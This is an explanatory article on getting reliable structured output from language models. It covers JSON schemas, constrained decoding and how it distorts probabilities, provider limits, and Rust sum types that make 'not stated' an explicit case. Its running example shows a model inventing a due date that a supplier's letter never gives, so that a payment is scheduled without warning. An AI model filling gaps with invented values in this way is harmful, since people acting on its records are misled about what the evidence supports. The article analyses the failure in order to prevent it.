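# Making uncertainty explicit in AI outputs through typed and structured interfaces

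## How a model's output becomes a program's action

A typed interface between a language model and a program specifies which fields the model's output must have and what kind of value each field may hold. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text. That is enough for a person reading a chat window, but a program that books flights or pays bills needs values such as numbers and dates in specific fields. Developers therefore ask models for *structured output*, output that must match a stated form, and pass it to ordinary software that acts on it, often before any person has read it.

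It is now fairly easy to get a model's output into the right form, but harder to convey doubt along with it. A clerk filling in a form for a colleague can write "not stated, please check" in the margin, whereas a program usually receives only a value, with no sign of how well the evidence supports it. Programming language designers have worked for decades on a related problem, how to stop a program from using a value in a way that makes no sense for it, and their main tool is the type system. Researchers and developers disagree about how far type systems, together with newer techniques for controlling what a model writes, can prevent programs from acting on unchecked claims.

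### From tokens to a tool call

A model writes its output one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and this text has no effect until a program acts on it. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers who build on the company's GPT models, describes how this happens. The application sends the model a request along with a list of tools, which are functions in the application. The guide's examples include fetching the weather and issuing refunds. The model replies with a tool call, which is text that names a tool and supplies its arguments, the values the tool needs. The application runs code with those values and sends back the result. The model then writes a final answer or calls another tool.

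The consequential part happens in the application's own code, after the tool call arrives and before the tool runs. A parser turns the text into a record, which is a set of named fields with values. The program then compares the tool's name with the names it knows, picks the matching function and runs it on the record. OpenAI's sample program, which fetches a horoscope, runs the function immediately after parsing the arguments, without checking where the star sign came from. That is reasonable for a horoscope, but whether it is reasonable for a refund depends on what else the program does.

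Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, define an *LLM call site* as the place where a program builds a request, calls a model and acts on the reply. They call an output *decision-relevant* when it can determine which operations run or when the program executes it as code. They single out these places because ordinary code has fixed behaviour that other code can rely on without checking again, whereas a model's reply varies from run to run and text in the input can steer it. Any guarantee about the reply therefore holds only where the surrounding program checks it.

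### A letter with no due date

Suppose a company uses an *agent*, a program in which a model chooses some of the actions, to deal with letters from suppliers. One letter, dated 1 December 2026, asks for 1,240 euros and prints an account number at the foot. It gives no due date. The agent fills in a payment record with four fields and may hand that record to a payment tool, which schedules a bank transfer. The developer has made all four fields required and has declared `due_date` to be a date. The model returns this:

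```json
{
  "amount": 1240,
  "currency": "EUR",
  "due_date": "2026-12-31",
  "account": "DE89370400440532013000"
}
```

The amount, currency and account number come from the letter, but the date does not. The model filled the gap with thirty days, a common payment term. This is a *fabrication*, a concrete value given when the input contains no evidence for one.

While processing the letter, the model can detect that the due date is missing as readily as it can read the amount, and in free prose it could have written "the letter gives no due date". Once it has written the field name `due_date`, however, only a date fits, and from the first digit of "2026" the output no longer shows that the date is missing. The parser receives ten characters that form a valid date, so the program handles the record as complete and the tool schedules a transfer for December 31.

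The developer made this loss possible by writing a form with no place for the answer "not stated". The model could still have asked for the missing value before starting the record. Anthropic's guide to its Claude models, *Tool use with Claude*, covers this situation. When a request lacks a required value, Anthropic expects its Opus models to be much more likely to recognise the gap and ask, while its Sonnet models may ask or may infer a reasonable value. In its example, a user asks "What's the weather?" without naming a place, and the model makes a tool call for New York. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* also warns that the model always tries to fit the form, which can lead it to invent values when the input is unrelated to the form. OpenAI suggests telling the model in the prompt to return empty values in such cases. SubQ's *Structured outputs* recommends agreed fallbacks such as 0, but a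 program cannot distinguish a fallback zero from a real one unless the developer has reserved that value.

A later check that uses only the record cannot recover what the model dropped. Suppose a second letter is identical to the first except that it does state 31 December as the due date. The correct record for that letter is, character for character, the record above, so any check whose verdict depends on the record alone must give both records the same verdict. To tell the two cases apart, a program has to consult the letter itself, or the record has to contain more than the date.

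### Types, schemas and two kinds of checking

A *type* is a label on a value that determines which operations a program may apply to it. A program may add two amounts or compare a due date with today's date. Multiplying a due date by an account number makes no sense, and a type system is meant to catch such mistakes.

A *schema* does a related job for data passed between programs. It is a machine-readable description of the fields and value types the data must have. Developers usually write schemas in JSON Schema, a language for describing data in JSON, the notation used for the record above. JSON Schema's *What is a schema?* lists six basic types: objects (sets of named fields), arrays (lists), numbers, strings of characters, true-or-false values and null, which stands for no value. JSON has no date type, so a date is written as a string, and the schema requires that string to look like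 a date.

Some fields need a tighter rule than "any string". An *enum* is a field whose value must come from a fixed list, so `currency` might allow only EUR, USD and GBP. For the missing due date, the most important idea is the *sum type*, a type with several named cases. A due date could be `Found`, with a date attached; `NotStated`, with nothing attached; or `Conflicting`, with the two dates that the letter gives in different places. A program that receives such a value must first check which case it has. JSON Schema can express the alternatives with the `anyOf` keyword. OpenAI requires every field in a schema to be present, so a developer who wants to allow for a missing date declares the field as "a date or null". This is a sum type with two cases, which programmers call an option type.

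When a model refuses a request for safety reasons, its response might not follow the developer's schema, so OpenAI's interface returns the refusal in a separate field. OpenAI's sample code checks for a refusal before using the data. There is no similar signal for missing information, such as the date of an undated letter, unless the developer adds one.

*Type checking*, in the strict sense, happens before a program runs, while *validation* happens as it runs, on each record that comes in. A compiler, the tool that translates a developer's code into something a computer can run, can establish before the letter arrives that, for instance, the payment function never receives a bare string where it expects a date. It can't check what a model will write later. Errors can therefore get through at the line of code that gives parsed text its type. In one of OpenAI's samples, written in the language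 TypeScript, the program parses the reply and simply declares that the result has the expected type. The compiler accepts this declaration without checking any data, so OpenAI adds that the developer must keep the type and the schema consistent.

Validation also checks less than its name might suggest. *JSON Schema*, a draft standard at the Internet Engineering Task Force (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), defines a validator as a process that tests whether an input belongs to the set of documents that the schema describes. The validator must accept or reject the input based only on the schema and the input itself. The draft notes that "outside verification" against other data is possible, but does not cover it. A validator that follows this rule therefore can't check the input against the supplier's letter.

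### Well-formed, permitted, true

People often say that an output is "valid" and leave it there. The word runs together three properties that come apart in practice.

An output is *well-formed* if it parses and matches its schema. In an example from Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, a booking system expects the number of passengers as an integer, but a model may return the word "two", the string "2", or the number 2. If two people are travelling, all three are correct, but only the number is well-formed. Anthropic guarantees that the model will return an integer in strict mode, but not that the integer will be correct.

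An output is *permitted* if the organisation's rules allow the program to act on it. The company might refuse transfers above 5,000 euros, or to accounts not on its list of approved suppliers. A schema can express some of these rules, such as a maximum amount. Others depend on relations between fields or on data stored elsewhere. According to JSON Schema's beginner documentation, developers should expect a second phase of checking, written in a general-purpose programming language, because a schema cannot contain arbitrary code. Permission is independent of truth. For example, the company may owe an approved supplier 6,000 euros and still not allow an agent to pay it.

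An output is *true* if its values match the facts they describe. The record for the supplier's letter is well-formed, and it is permitted under the rules just mentioned if the supplier is on the list, but its due date has no support in the letter. A value that satisfies the schema but is wrong is a *semantic error*. The fabricated date may not be one, because the contract with this supplier might really specify thirty days. A value can also have support in the input and still be false, for example if the model faithfully copies an account number from a letter that a fraudster sent. Any claim that a value was checked therefore has to include what it was checked against.

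Each filled field amounts to a claim, here "this invoice falls due on 31 December". A claim is *unverified* at a given point in a program if no step up to that point has compared the value with evidence outside the record, such as the letter, the contract or the supplier file, in a way that could have led the program to reject it. Schema validation does not count, since it consults no such evidence. A line in the prompt telling the model never to guess does not count either. Weng and colleagues call that kind of rule *prompt-only*. They call a rule *code-checked* if the program tests it, and *capability-bound* if the model has no means of breaking it, for example because the program never offers it the tool. Under this definition, even the correctly copied 1,240 euros is an unverified claim until something compares it with the letter.

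An unverified claim *passes silently* if it reaches an action and no step on the way treats it differently for being unverified. A claim reaches an action when its value determines which branch the program takes or becomes an argument to a tool that changes something outside the program. A step can treat the claim differently by holding a payment based on it, sending the payment to a person, or attaching a warning that the next component uses. A payment held for review is still based on an unverified claim, but the claim has not passed silently.

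A tester can find this out by running the agent on the letter without a due date. If the resulting record contains a date anyway, the tester can compare what happens next with how the agent handles a letter that states the same date. If the branch, the tool call and the notices to staff are all identical, the program accepted the unsupported date without flagging it. Reading the code is less reliable because a missing check leaves no trace there, as Weng and colleagues point out. The inspector has to write down beforehand what the path should check.

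### Four positions

The most widely deployed approach is to enforce the schema during generation by blocking any token that would break it. Programs fail when a field is missing or a number arrives as a word, and each failure requires a retry. Anthropic presents strict mode as the basis for agents that work consistently at scale, with no need to validate and retry tool calls. Defenders of this approach argue that guaranteeing the form simplifies every later check, even though the values may still be false.

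A second camp wants "unknown" to be a case that programs must handle. If `due_date` is a sum type, the payment code needs a branch for `NotStated`, and a compiler that checks for missing cases will reject code without one. The developer then has to decide, before any letter arrives, what the company does about missing dates.

Others would let actions use only verified values. The payment tool would accept only a *verified* date, which is a separate type. Only one approved function can create values of that type, and it does so after comparing the date with the letter or the contract. Programmers then cannot forget the check in ordinary code, because a record straight from the model has the wrong type for the tool.

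The remaining position is that typed interfaces are part of the problem. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, argue that an interface passes on a component's decision but not how fragile it was, so a near-tie between two readings produces the same tool call as a confident reading. Worse, a neat structured field looks as if it has been validated. They call this effect *confidence laundering* and propose that components pass on, along with each value, a representation of doubt drawn from the model's internal states. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, add that if an uncertainty signal is lost between components, people overseeing the system from outside cannot restore it.

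A single program could combine parts of all four, and the disagreement is mostly about which parts are effective. Making "unknown" a case helps only if models choose it when the letter gives no date; if they still write one, the `NotStated` branch never runs. Enforcing the form has little downside unless the restriction makes the answers worse. It is also nearly enough if well-formed outputs are seldom wrong, but if they are often wrong, a developer needs to know which checks catch the errors. The proposal for verified types depends on who may declare a claim verified, because a "verified" date means little if the model that wrote it may also approve it. The choice between sum types and the richer carriers that Shi and colleagues want depends on whether a developer can list the relevant kinds of doubt in advance. Every check strict enough to stop the invented date will also stop some correct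 payments, which somebody then has to release by hand.

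## How constrained decoding forces output into a schema

*Constrained decoding* enforces a schema while the model generates its output. Software blocks every token that would break the schema, so a finished output follows it.

In an article published by JSON Schema (2025), the company .txt, which makes the decoding library Outlines, argues for this approach. A model that returns valid JSON 95% of the time still halts a data pipeline the other 5%. Retries take time and money, and may also fail. Engineering teams told .txt that up to half of their integration work goes into getting outputs into the right format. That figure comes from a company with a product to sell, but the design argument does not depend on it. The schema that a team already uses to validate data can also guide generation, which keeps the two consistent and lets testers concentrate on whether the values are correct.

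Perhaps the best argument for enforcement is that it makes a compiler's checks apply to what the model writes. If `currency` allows only EUR, USD and GBP, a program with three branches handles every currency it can receive. Without enforcement, it also needs branches for "euros", "€" and any other variant the model writes. Similarly, code that handles a `NotStated` due date is useful only if missing dates arrive as `NotStated` rather than as "n/a" or "TBC".

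### The decoding loop

At each step, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Ordinary decoding picks one of them, usually at random in proportion to these probabilities. Constrained decoding adds an engine that works as follows:

1. Before generation starts, the engine compiles the schema into an automaton or a grammar, a set of rules for what may come next at each point in the text.
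2. At each step, it finds the permitted tokens. It permits a token if at least one valid output begins with the text so far followed by that token.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero.
4. It renormalises, which means dividing the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1 again.
5. It samples a token from the result, appends it and returns to step 2. The loop stops at the end marker, which the engine permits only once the output is complete.

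After `"due_date": "2026`, for instance, the only character that fits is a hyphen. A *finite automaton* can handle a date because it only has to track how much of the pattern the text has completed. Nested records need a *context-free grammar* because the engine must keep track of which brackets are still open. Some schema rules are harder still, such as requiring all items in a list to be different, because each item must be checked against every earlier one. At the end of 2025, .txt was still working on enforcing that rule during generation.

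Tokens complicate step 2 because they do not line up with the grammar's symbols. For example, one token may contain both the quotation mark that ends a string and the comma after it. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found that an engine that handles such tokens poorly can significantly reduce accuracy by forcing the model to split text in unusual ways. The paper's decoder, DOMINO, enforces the grammar while interfering as little as possible.

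The loop works with any method of picking tokens, but it needs the model's probabilities. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) noted that OpenAI's service did not provide them for the whole vocabulary, so outside developers could not add enforcement themselves. The providers have since built enforcement into their services. Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) announced a public beta in November 2025, and the feature became generally available in February 2026.

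### Outlines, XGrammar and JSONSchemaBench

Developers who run their own models can choose among several engines. Outlines turns a schema into regular expressions, or text patterns. *XGrammar* (2024) works with context-free grammars. It checks tokens in advance if their validity does not depend on the surrounding structure, and checks the rest during generation. This made it up to 100 times faster than earlier engines. Its successor, *XGrammar-2* (2026), is built for agents, whose tools and schemas change from one request to the next.

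*JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) compared six constrained decoding engines, including OpenAI's and Google's, using 9,558 schemas, most of them from real software. One engine, Outlines, typically took between 3 and 8 seconds to compile a schema, while another, Guidance, took about a hundredth of a second or less. With Guidance, the model also produced tokens about twice as fast as it did without constraints. When the schema allows only one continuation, such as the next field name, Guidance can add it without running the model.

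Geng and colleagues say an engine *truly covers* a schema if it permits every output the schema allows and blocks all others. A validator can catch an engine that is too loose, but not one that is too strict. If a faulty engine blocked `null` in a field declared as "a date or null", every record would contain a date and pass validation. True coverage is hard to measure because a schema usually allows infinitely many outputs, so the benchmark checked the outputs a small model produced. The closed engines of OpenAI and Google handled the fewest schemas but complied very reliably with those they accepted. These results are from early 2025, and Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* later announced support for more of JSON Schema.

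### What blocking does to the probabilities

Let p(v) be the probability that the model gives to token v at some step. The *feasible mass* Z is the sum of p(v) over the permitted tokens. After blocking and renormalising, the probability of a permitted token is

q(v) = p(v) / Z

and every other token has probability zero. The standard measure of how far q has moved from p is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average of log(q(v)/p(v)) with each token weighted by q(v). For every permitted token that ratio is 1/Z, so

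KL(q‖p) = log(1/Z) = −log Z.

If the model was certain to choose a permitted token anyway, Z is 1 and the divergence is zero. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) also shows that q is the closest distribution to p, by this measure, among those that use only permitted tokens, so blocking changes the model's probabilities at any single step as little as the constraint allows.

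That can still be a great deal. Suppose the company also wants to record the tone of each supplier's letter, and a bare invoice gives no indication of it. The model would mostly write "unknown", but the developer's enum lists only "mixed", "negative" and "positive". If each value is a single token, the numbers are:

| Value | Model's probability | After blocking |
|---|---|---|
| unknown | 0.90 | 0 |
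| mixed | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| negative | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| positive | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Here Z is 0.10 and the divergence, using natural logarithms, is about 2.3. "Mixed" is still twice as likely as "negative", but renormalising has removed the 0.90 probability that the model assigned to outputs outside the schema. The program receives "mixed", and if it also reads the renormalised probability as confidence, it gets 60% for a value to which the model assigned 6%.

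Without enforcement, the model would probably have written "unknown" even though the enum didn't include it. The validator would have rejected the record, and someone would have found out that the enum was missing a value. Enforcement prevents that validation error, which would have been the only sign of the missing value.

An engine could report Z as a warning, since it has to compute the sum anyway, but Z is hard to interpret because, as Reddy and colleagues point out, it is often low for reasons unrelated to the content. For example, a model that would naturally begin "The answer is" gives little probability to an opening brace. In their small example, a one-field record for the answer to an equation, Z stayed below 0.53 at every token and was close to zero for the first few. They call the sum of the divergences over the whole output the *projection tax*.

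The model can also invent a value when Z is high. Once the output reads `"due_date": "`, a model that has seen the schema may put nearly all its probability on digits, whether or not the letter gives a date. Blocking other tokens then changes almost nothing, so if the letter gives no date, the model would invent one even without the constraint.

### One token at a time

Blocking invalid tokens can change how often the model gives each answer, even if the enum includes every answer it might give. The decoder checks whether a token can lead to a valid output, but not how likely the model is to produce a valid output after that token.

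Suppose a `terms` field allows only "net 30" and "due on receipt", and the model gives the first tokens "net" and "due" a probability of 0.5 each. Both can begin a permitted value, so blocking invalid tokens leaves their probabilities unchanged. Without constraints, the model would follow "net" with "30" only 10% of the time and with "45" the rest of the time, while it would complete "due" as "due on receipt" 90% of the time. With constraints, only "30" can follow "net", so the decoder outputs "net 30" half the time, although the model gave it a probability of 0.05, against 0.45 for "due on receipt". Sampling among whole valid outputs would keep those proportions, producing "net 30" 10% of the time (0.05/0.50) and "due on receipt" 90% of the time (0.45/0.50).

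Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, named the task of sampling in the second way *grammar-aligned decoding*. It requires weighting each permitted token by c(v), the probability that the model, continuing freely from v, would end up with a valid output:

q\*(v) = p(v)·c(v) / Σ p(w)·c(w),

where the sum runs over the permitted tokens w. In the example, c is 0.1 for "net" and 0.9 for "due". Ordinary blocking in effect replaces c with 1 for every permitted token. As Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, proved, that gives the right probabilities at a step only if c is the same for all permitted tokens.

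Park and colleagues demonstrated the effect by asking the model Mixtral for a binary string ending in 1. Unconstrained, it complied about 90% of the time. When they imposed a grammar that allowed 00000 and any five-digit string starting with 1, only 30% of the outputs ended in 1, because an initial 0 left 00000 as the only way to finish. The distortion also occurs with JSON. Nie and colleagues tested the model Qwen3-8B on sets of 3 to 24 valid JSON strings and measured the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outputs. It ranged from 0.17 to 0.68. In the payment-terms example it is 0.4.

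A plain retry loop, which discards invalid outputs and repeats the same request, does not have this problem. Park and colleagues note that this method, called *rejection sampling*, gives exactly the right distribution but is impractically slow when few attempts are valid. In the payment-terms example, half the attempts are valid, so the loop would need two on average.

Computing c exactly is impractical in general, so researchers approximate it. Park and colleagues' ASAp algorithm starts as ordinary blocking and, after each output, lowers its estimates for beginnings that turned out to lead mostly to invalid text. ASAp can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge, according to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025). *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) keeps the exact distribution by using rejection sampling and recording which beginnings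 have failed.

In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose SHIM, a correction that needs less computation. They draw 1,000 unconstrained outputs for each grammar, note which are valid and train a small model to estimate c from the state of the parser. Across their grammars, SHIM cut the divergence from the correct distribution to between a fifth and a quarter of its value under blocking, and generation took at most 1.25 times as long. They tested it on formulas and database queries, so it is unclear how much it would help with something like a payment record.

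None of these methods can restore an option that the schema leaves out. "Net 45" had a probability of 0.45 but cannot appear. In the letter-tone example, each permitted token is a complete valid value, so c is 1 for each and "mixed" stays at 0.60. Only the developer can fix that, by adding "unknown" to the enum.

### Enforcing the types of a programming language

Some agents write code instead of filling in records. A grammar can guarantee that a program's brackets match, but it cannot check whether a variable exists or whether a function accepts the value passed to it. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) extended constrained decoding to enforce these rules, first for a small typed language and then for TypeScript. The engine tracks the types in the unfinished program and blocks a token if no continuation could pass the type checker. For example, if a payment function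 takes a date, the model can begin the argument with a text variable only if some further operation could turn the text into a date.

Across a range of models, the method more than halved the number of compilation errors. It also made the programs work correctly more often, but a program with correct types can still do the wrong thing, such as pay the wrong supplier. The benefit also depends on the model. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) found that a small model, Gemma-2-2B, gained more than the larger Qwen-2.5-32B when the constraints matched the language the task required.

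### What the providers support

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each enforce only part of JSON Schema, so the same schema can give different protection depending on the service. Two rules that the company might add to its payment record show this:

| Rule in the schema | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum for `amount` | Supported | Error | Supported |
| Text pattern for `account` | Supported | Supported if simple | Not on the supported list |

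OpenAI and Anthropic return an error when a schema contains a rule they do not support. Google's *Structured outputs*, a guide to its Gemini models, says the model ignores unsupported properties. A developer who relies on a pattern for account numbers might therefore never learn that the pattern is not enforced.

The limits also affect how easily a developer can allow for missing information. OpenAI does not accept a choice between alternatives at the top level of a schema, so a choice between a complete record and a statement that the record cannot be completed has to go inside a field. Anthropic allows at most 16 fields with alternative types, such as "a date or null", across all the strict schemas in a request, because these fields greatly increase the computation needed for compilation. Five payment tools with four such fields each would exceed the limit. For schemas that are too complex,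 Anthropic suggests making optional fields required and having the model supply a default where a reasonable one always exists. A default is harmless for a page size, but for a due date it would add the thirty days that the supplier never mentioned.

Anthropic also has a citations feature, which links statements to passages in the source documents. It rejects requests that combine this feature with JSON outputs, because the citations would interrupt the JSON. A developer who wants to know which line of the letter a date came from has to add a field for it, and what the model enters there is unverified.

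### The exact guarantee

If the engine has compiled the schema correctly and generation ends normally, the output follows the compiled rules, even if the model has badly misread the letter. This guarantee covers only the rules that the engine enforces, and an ordinary string can contain almost any text. A pattern can require an account number to begin with two letters, but it cannot check that the account belongs to the supplier. A free-text `note` field can contain a false statement, or an instruction copied from a fraudulent letter, which another model may later read. Google tells developers to validate values in their own code before using them. The grammar also doesn't apply to any reasoning that Claude does before its answer, because Anthropic wants the model to think freely first.

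Output can still fail to match the schema when generation does not end normally. At Anthropic, a safety refusal takes precedence over the schema, but the request still returns a success status code, so a program has to check the stop reason to detect the refusal. Output that hits the token limit can break off mid-record, and OpenAI and Anthropic both mark such replies as incomplete. Enforcing the schema can contribute to this problem. In comments that Simon Willison quoted on his blog, Ted Sanders of OpenAI explained that a confused model can keep printing technically valid text without ever closing the object, until it reaches the limit.

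Anthropic documents one further exception, which occurs without any signal. Enum values may come back with different capitalisation, so a program that compares them exactly can receive a value it has no branch for. Anthropic advises developers to ignore case when comparing.

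## The case for making "unknown" a value that programs must handle

When an engine enforces a schema, the model can output only the cases the developer wrote down, and the payment record had no case for a missing due date. Advocates of typed programming want to add the missing case to the schema, so that the model can report it, and to the program's own types, so that the compiler rejects code that ignores it.

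The argument starts from the fact that people forget. A written rule to check for missing dates works only if every developer, including those who join later, remembers it at every line that uses a date. A compiler checks all those lines every time someone builds the program.

### Option types and result types

In the programming language Rust, the option type for a date is `Option<Date>`, and its two cases are `Some(date)` and `None`. Haskell calls the same type `Maybe Date`. A function that takes a `Date` does not accept an `Option<Date>`, so the programmer has to unpack it first. Rust's documentation shows the standard way to do this, a `match` with one piece of code for `Some` and another for `None`. A *result type* also includes a reason when there is no date, and its cases are `Ok(date)` and `Err(reason)`.

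Most programs use a date in several steps. To send a reminder five working days before each payment, for example, the company's code reads the due date, looks up the bank's calendar and counts back. In Rust, the programmer can put a question mark after each step. If the step produced a value, the next step receives it, and if not, the whole function returns `None` at once. The undated letter therefore produces no reminder, rather than one calculated from an invented date. But the caller can't tell whether `None` means an undated letter or a calendar that ends before the due date. With a result type, the same question mark returns the reason the step failed.

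### Total functions, and how they can still invent values

A function is *total* if it returns a value of its declared type for every input it accepts, and *partial* if some inputs have no answer. In *Parse, don't validate*, Alexis King (2019) illustrates the difference with `head`, which returns the first item of a list. An empty list has no first item, so `head` is partial, and Haskell's compiler warns about the missing case. King describes two ways to make `head` total. One is to return a `Maybe`, which leaves every caller to handle `Nothing`. The other is to accept only a *non-empty list*, a type that stores the first item separately from the rest, so that the first item always exists.

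*Elementary Strong Functional Programming* (Turner, 1995) proposed building a whole language from total functions, and *Total Functional Programming* (Turner, 2004) returned to the idea. In such a language, an expression of type integer always produces an integer, whereas in an ordinary language it does so only if the computation finishes without an error. *Total functional programming* (Seo, 2015), a summary of the 2004 paper, gives `loop n = 1 + loop n` as an example of a definition that this rules out. It looks like a function from integers to integers, but subtracting `loop 0` from both sides of `loop 0 = 1 + loop 0` gives 0 = 1.

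Turner's compiler would exclude such definitions by inspecting the program's text. Every case analysis must cover every case, and a function may call itself only on a part of its input, such as the rest of a list. Another rule bans certain recursive types that would otherwise allow endless computations. Some algorithms must be rewritten to follow these rules, although Turner found that about 80% of those he ordinarily wrote already followed them. He adds a separate kind of potentially infinite data for programs that must run indefinitely, such as operating systems.

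However, requiring functions to be total does not by itself bring "unknown" into a program. Turner also requires built-in operations to be total, and he makes division total by setting 0/0 = 0. For `head` on an empty list, he sees two obvious solutions, which are to return a sum type or to make the caller supply a fallback value. A function that returns "thirty days from today" for every undated letter is also total, but it fabricates a date just as the model did. A total function must return something for an undated letter, and it can return "not stated" only if its result type has a case for missing dates.

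### The payment record with three cases

In Rust, the due date from the supplier's letter could have this type:

```rust
enum DueDate {
    Found(Date, String),      // the date, and the passage that states it
    NotStated,
    Conflicting(Vec<Date>),   // all the dates that the letter gives
}
```

The schema offers the model the same three alternatives. For the undated letter, the record can now be:

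```json
{
  "amount": 1240,
  "currency": "EUR",
  "due_date": { "case": "NotStated" },
  "account": "DE89370400440532013000"
}
```

A letter that does state 31 December would produce `Found`, with the date and the sentence it came from, so the two letters would no longer produce identical records.

Suppose the developer writes the payment function with only dated letters in mind:

```rust
fn pay(invoice: &Invoice, due: DueDate) {
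    match due {
        DueDate::Found(date, _) => schedule_transfer(invoice, date),
        DueDate::Conflicting(dates) => ask_staff(invoice, dates),
    }
}
```

This code does not compile. Rust's error reference calls the problem "non-exhaustive patterns", and the error message names the missing case, `NotStated`. The compiler can find the missing case without any letter as input. As Rust's *Pattern and Exhaustiveness Checking* explains, it checks whether a hypothetical final branch that accepts anything could ever match a value that the earlier branches miss. Here that branch would match `NotStated`, so the list is incomplete. The developer can't skip the `match` either, because `schedule_transfer` takes a `Date` and `due` is a `DueDate`.

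The corrected function needs one more line:

```rust
fn pay(invoice: &Invoice, due: DueDate) {
    match due {
        DueDate::Found(date, _) => schedule_transfer(invoice, date),
        DueDate::NotStated => request_due_date(invoice),
        DueDate::Conflicting(dates) => ask_staff(invoice, dates),
    }
}
```

This helps most when the program changes. If the company later adds a fourth case, `Illegible`, for bad scans, every `match` that lists the cases by name stops compiling until someone decides what it should do with an illegible date. In a large program, the compiler errors give the developer a list of places to revisit.

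The sum type has no date to read in the `NotStated` case. A simpler design, which keeps `due_date` as a date and adds a Boolean called `enough_information`, lets code read the date without checking the Boolean. It also lets a record contradict itself by holding a date while `enough_information` is false. King warns against adding a Boolean to a record just because the function at hand needs one.

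### Checking once and keeping the result

One objection is that "unknown" will spread through the code. If every function that uses a payment has to handle three kinds of due date, developers will get tired of writing the same branches and look for shortcuts.

King argues that a check should return a more informative type than it received. In the essay's example, a program reads a list of configuration directories, checks that it is not empty, and passes on the same list. Later code asks for the first item, gets a `Maybe`, and has to handle a `Nothing` that the check has already ruled out. The programmer fills that branch with an error message that begins "should never happen". If someone later removes the check, the program still compiles, and the supposedly impossible branch can run. If the check instead returns a non-empty list type, the later code doesn't need that branch. Removing the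 check then causes a compile error, because the later code no longer receives the type it needs.

For payments, this means unpacking `DueDate` once, soon after the model's reply arrives. A function takes the extracted record and returns either a `ReadyPayment`, whose due date is a plain `Date`, or the reason why the record isn't ready. The rest of the payment code accepts only a `ReadyPayment` and never mentions `NotStated`. (Nothing yet stops other code from building a `ReadyPayment` around a made-up date. Types that only approved code can create address that.)

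The timing of the check also matters. King uses *shotgun parsing*, a term from security research, for scattering checks through the code that processes the data. Suppose a letter covers two invoices and only the first has a due date. A program that checks each date just before paying would pay the first invoice before finding that the second has no due date, and might have to recover the money. A program that converts the whole letter first would find the missing date before paying anything.

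### A missing key, a null and a reason

JSON has two easily confused ways to leave a value out. A field is *optional* if its key may be absent, and *nullable* if the key is present but its value may be null. In the documentation of dottxt, the maker of Outlines, an absent key means "we didn't ask" or "not applicable", while a null means that someone asked and the answer is unknown. Including an explicit reason also records why it is unknown.

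| What the record holds | What happened | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| No `due_date` key | Nobody looked for a date | Process the letter again |
| `null` | The model looked and reported no date | Find out why |
| `NotStated` | The letter gives no date | Ask the supplier |
| `Conflicting` | The letter gives several dates | Have a person compare them |

A program that turns all four into one "none" can't choose among these actions. Its statistics will also be less accurate. If 300 old records have no due date because an earlier version of the form had no field for one, a report on "suppliers who omit due dates" will include them all.

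Common tools treat different kinds of missing information as the same without the developer noticing. As dottxt points out, giving a field the default `None` in Pydantic, a Python library for describing data, makes it both optional and nullable. A record without the key and a record with a null then both load as `None`. By contrast, OpenAI's strict mode requires every key, so "we didn't ask" needs a named value. A field that accepts only one date or null also forces the model to pick one of two conflicting dates or discard both.

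Each case needs its own branch, so adding more cases is not always better. A case is worth adding if the program would handle it differently from the others. For example, "not stated" and "illegible" deserve separate names if the first leads to a letter to the supplier and the second to a new scan.

### Ways round the compiler

The compiler guarantees that `pay` contains a branch for `NotStated`, but only testing can show whether the model ever selects that case. The compiler also doesn't check that the branch does something sensible. If the developer writes `NotStated => schedule_transfer(invoice, thirty_days_from_now())`, the program compiles, and the supplier gets paid on a date that nobody agreed to.

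Types can even add to the pressure to produce a date. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes ELBA, a system in which a model writes small Haskell programs. ELBA infers the required type from the surrounding code and includes it in the request. In one example, the prompt is only "parse this", but the next function compares dates by year, so the request specifies that the model must produce a `Date`, even if the text is ambiguous. If the program has the wrong type, ELBA returns the error and the model tries again. This is convenient when a date exists, but for an undated letter the inferred type excludes the right answer unless the developer asked for a `Maybe Date`, and retrying can't fix that.

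Developers also have several ways to satisfy the compiler without thinking about the missing case. The most direct is *forced unwrapping*. Rust's `unwrap()` takes the value out of an option or result and, if there is none, stops the running code with an error called a panic. Rust's documentation describes its use as "generally discouraged". A panic of this kind led to an outage at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, traces the failure to a database change that filled a configuration file with duplicate entries. The file normally listed about 60 features for a model that scores how likely each visitor is to be a bot. The duplicates pushed it past the limit of 200, and new Rust software that called `unwrap()` on the resulting error panicked. Visitors to sites across the network saw error pages, and most traffic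 took about three hours to recover.

Cloudflare's older software received the same bad file and did not crash. It gave all traffic a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots would have turned away many genuine visitors. The zero had no evidence behind it and raised no error. It still did less damage than the crash, and for that reason engineers moved two services back to the older software during the outage. For a website, a wrong score may be better than no page. For a payment, stopping is usually better, because a halted transfer can go out tomorrow and a wrong one may be hard to recover. Forced unwrapping is a poor way to run a service, but it does stop a program from making a payment based on an unknown date.

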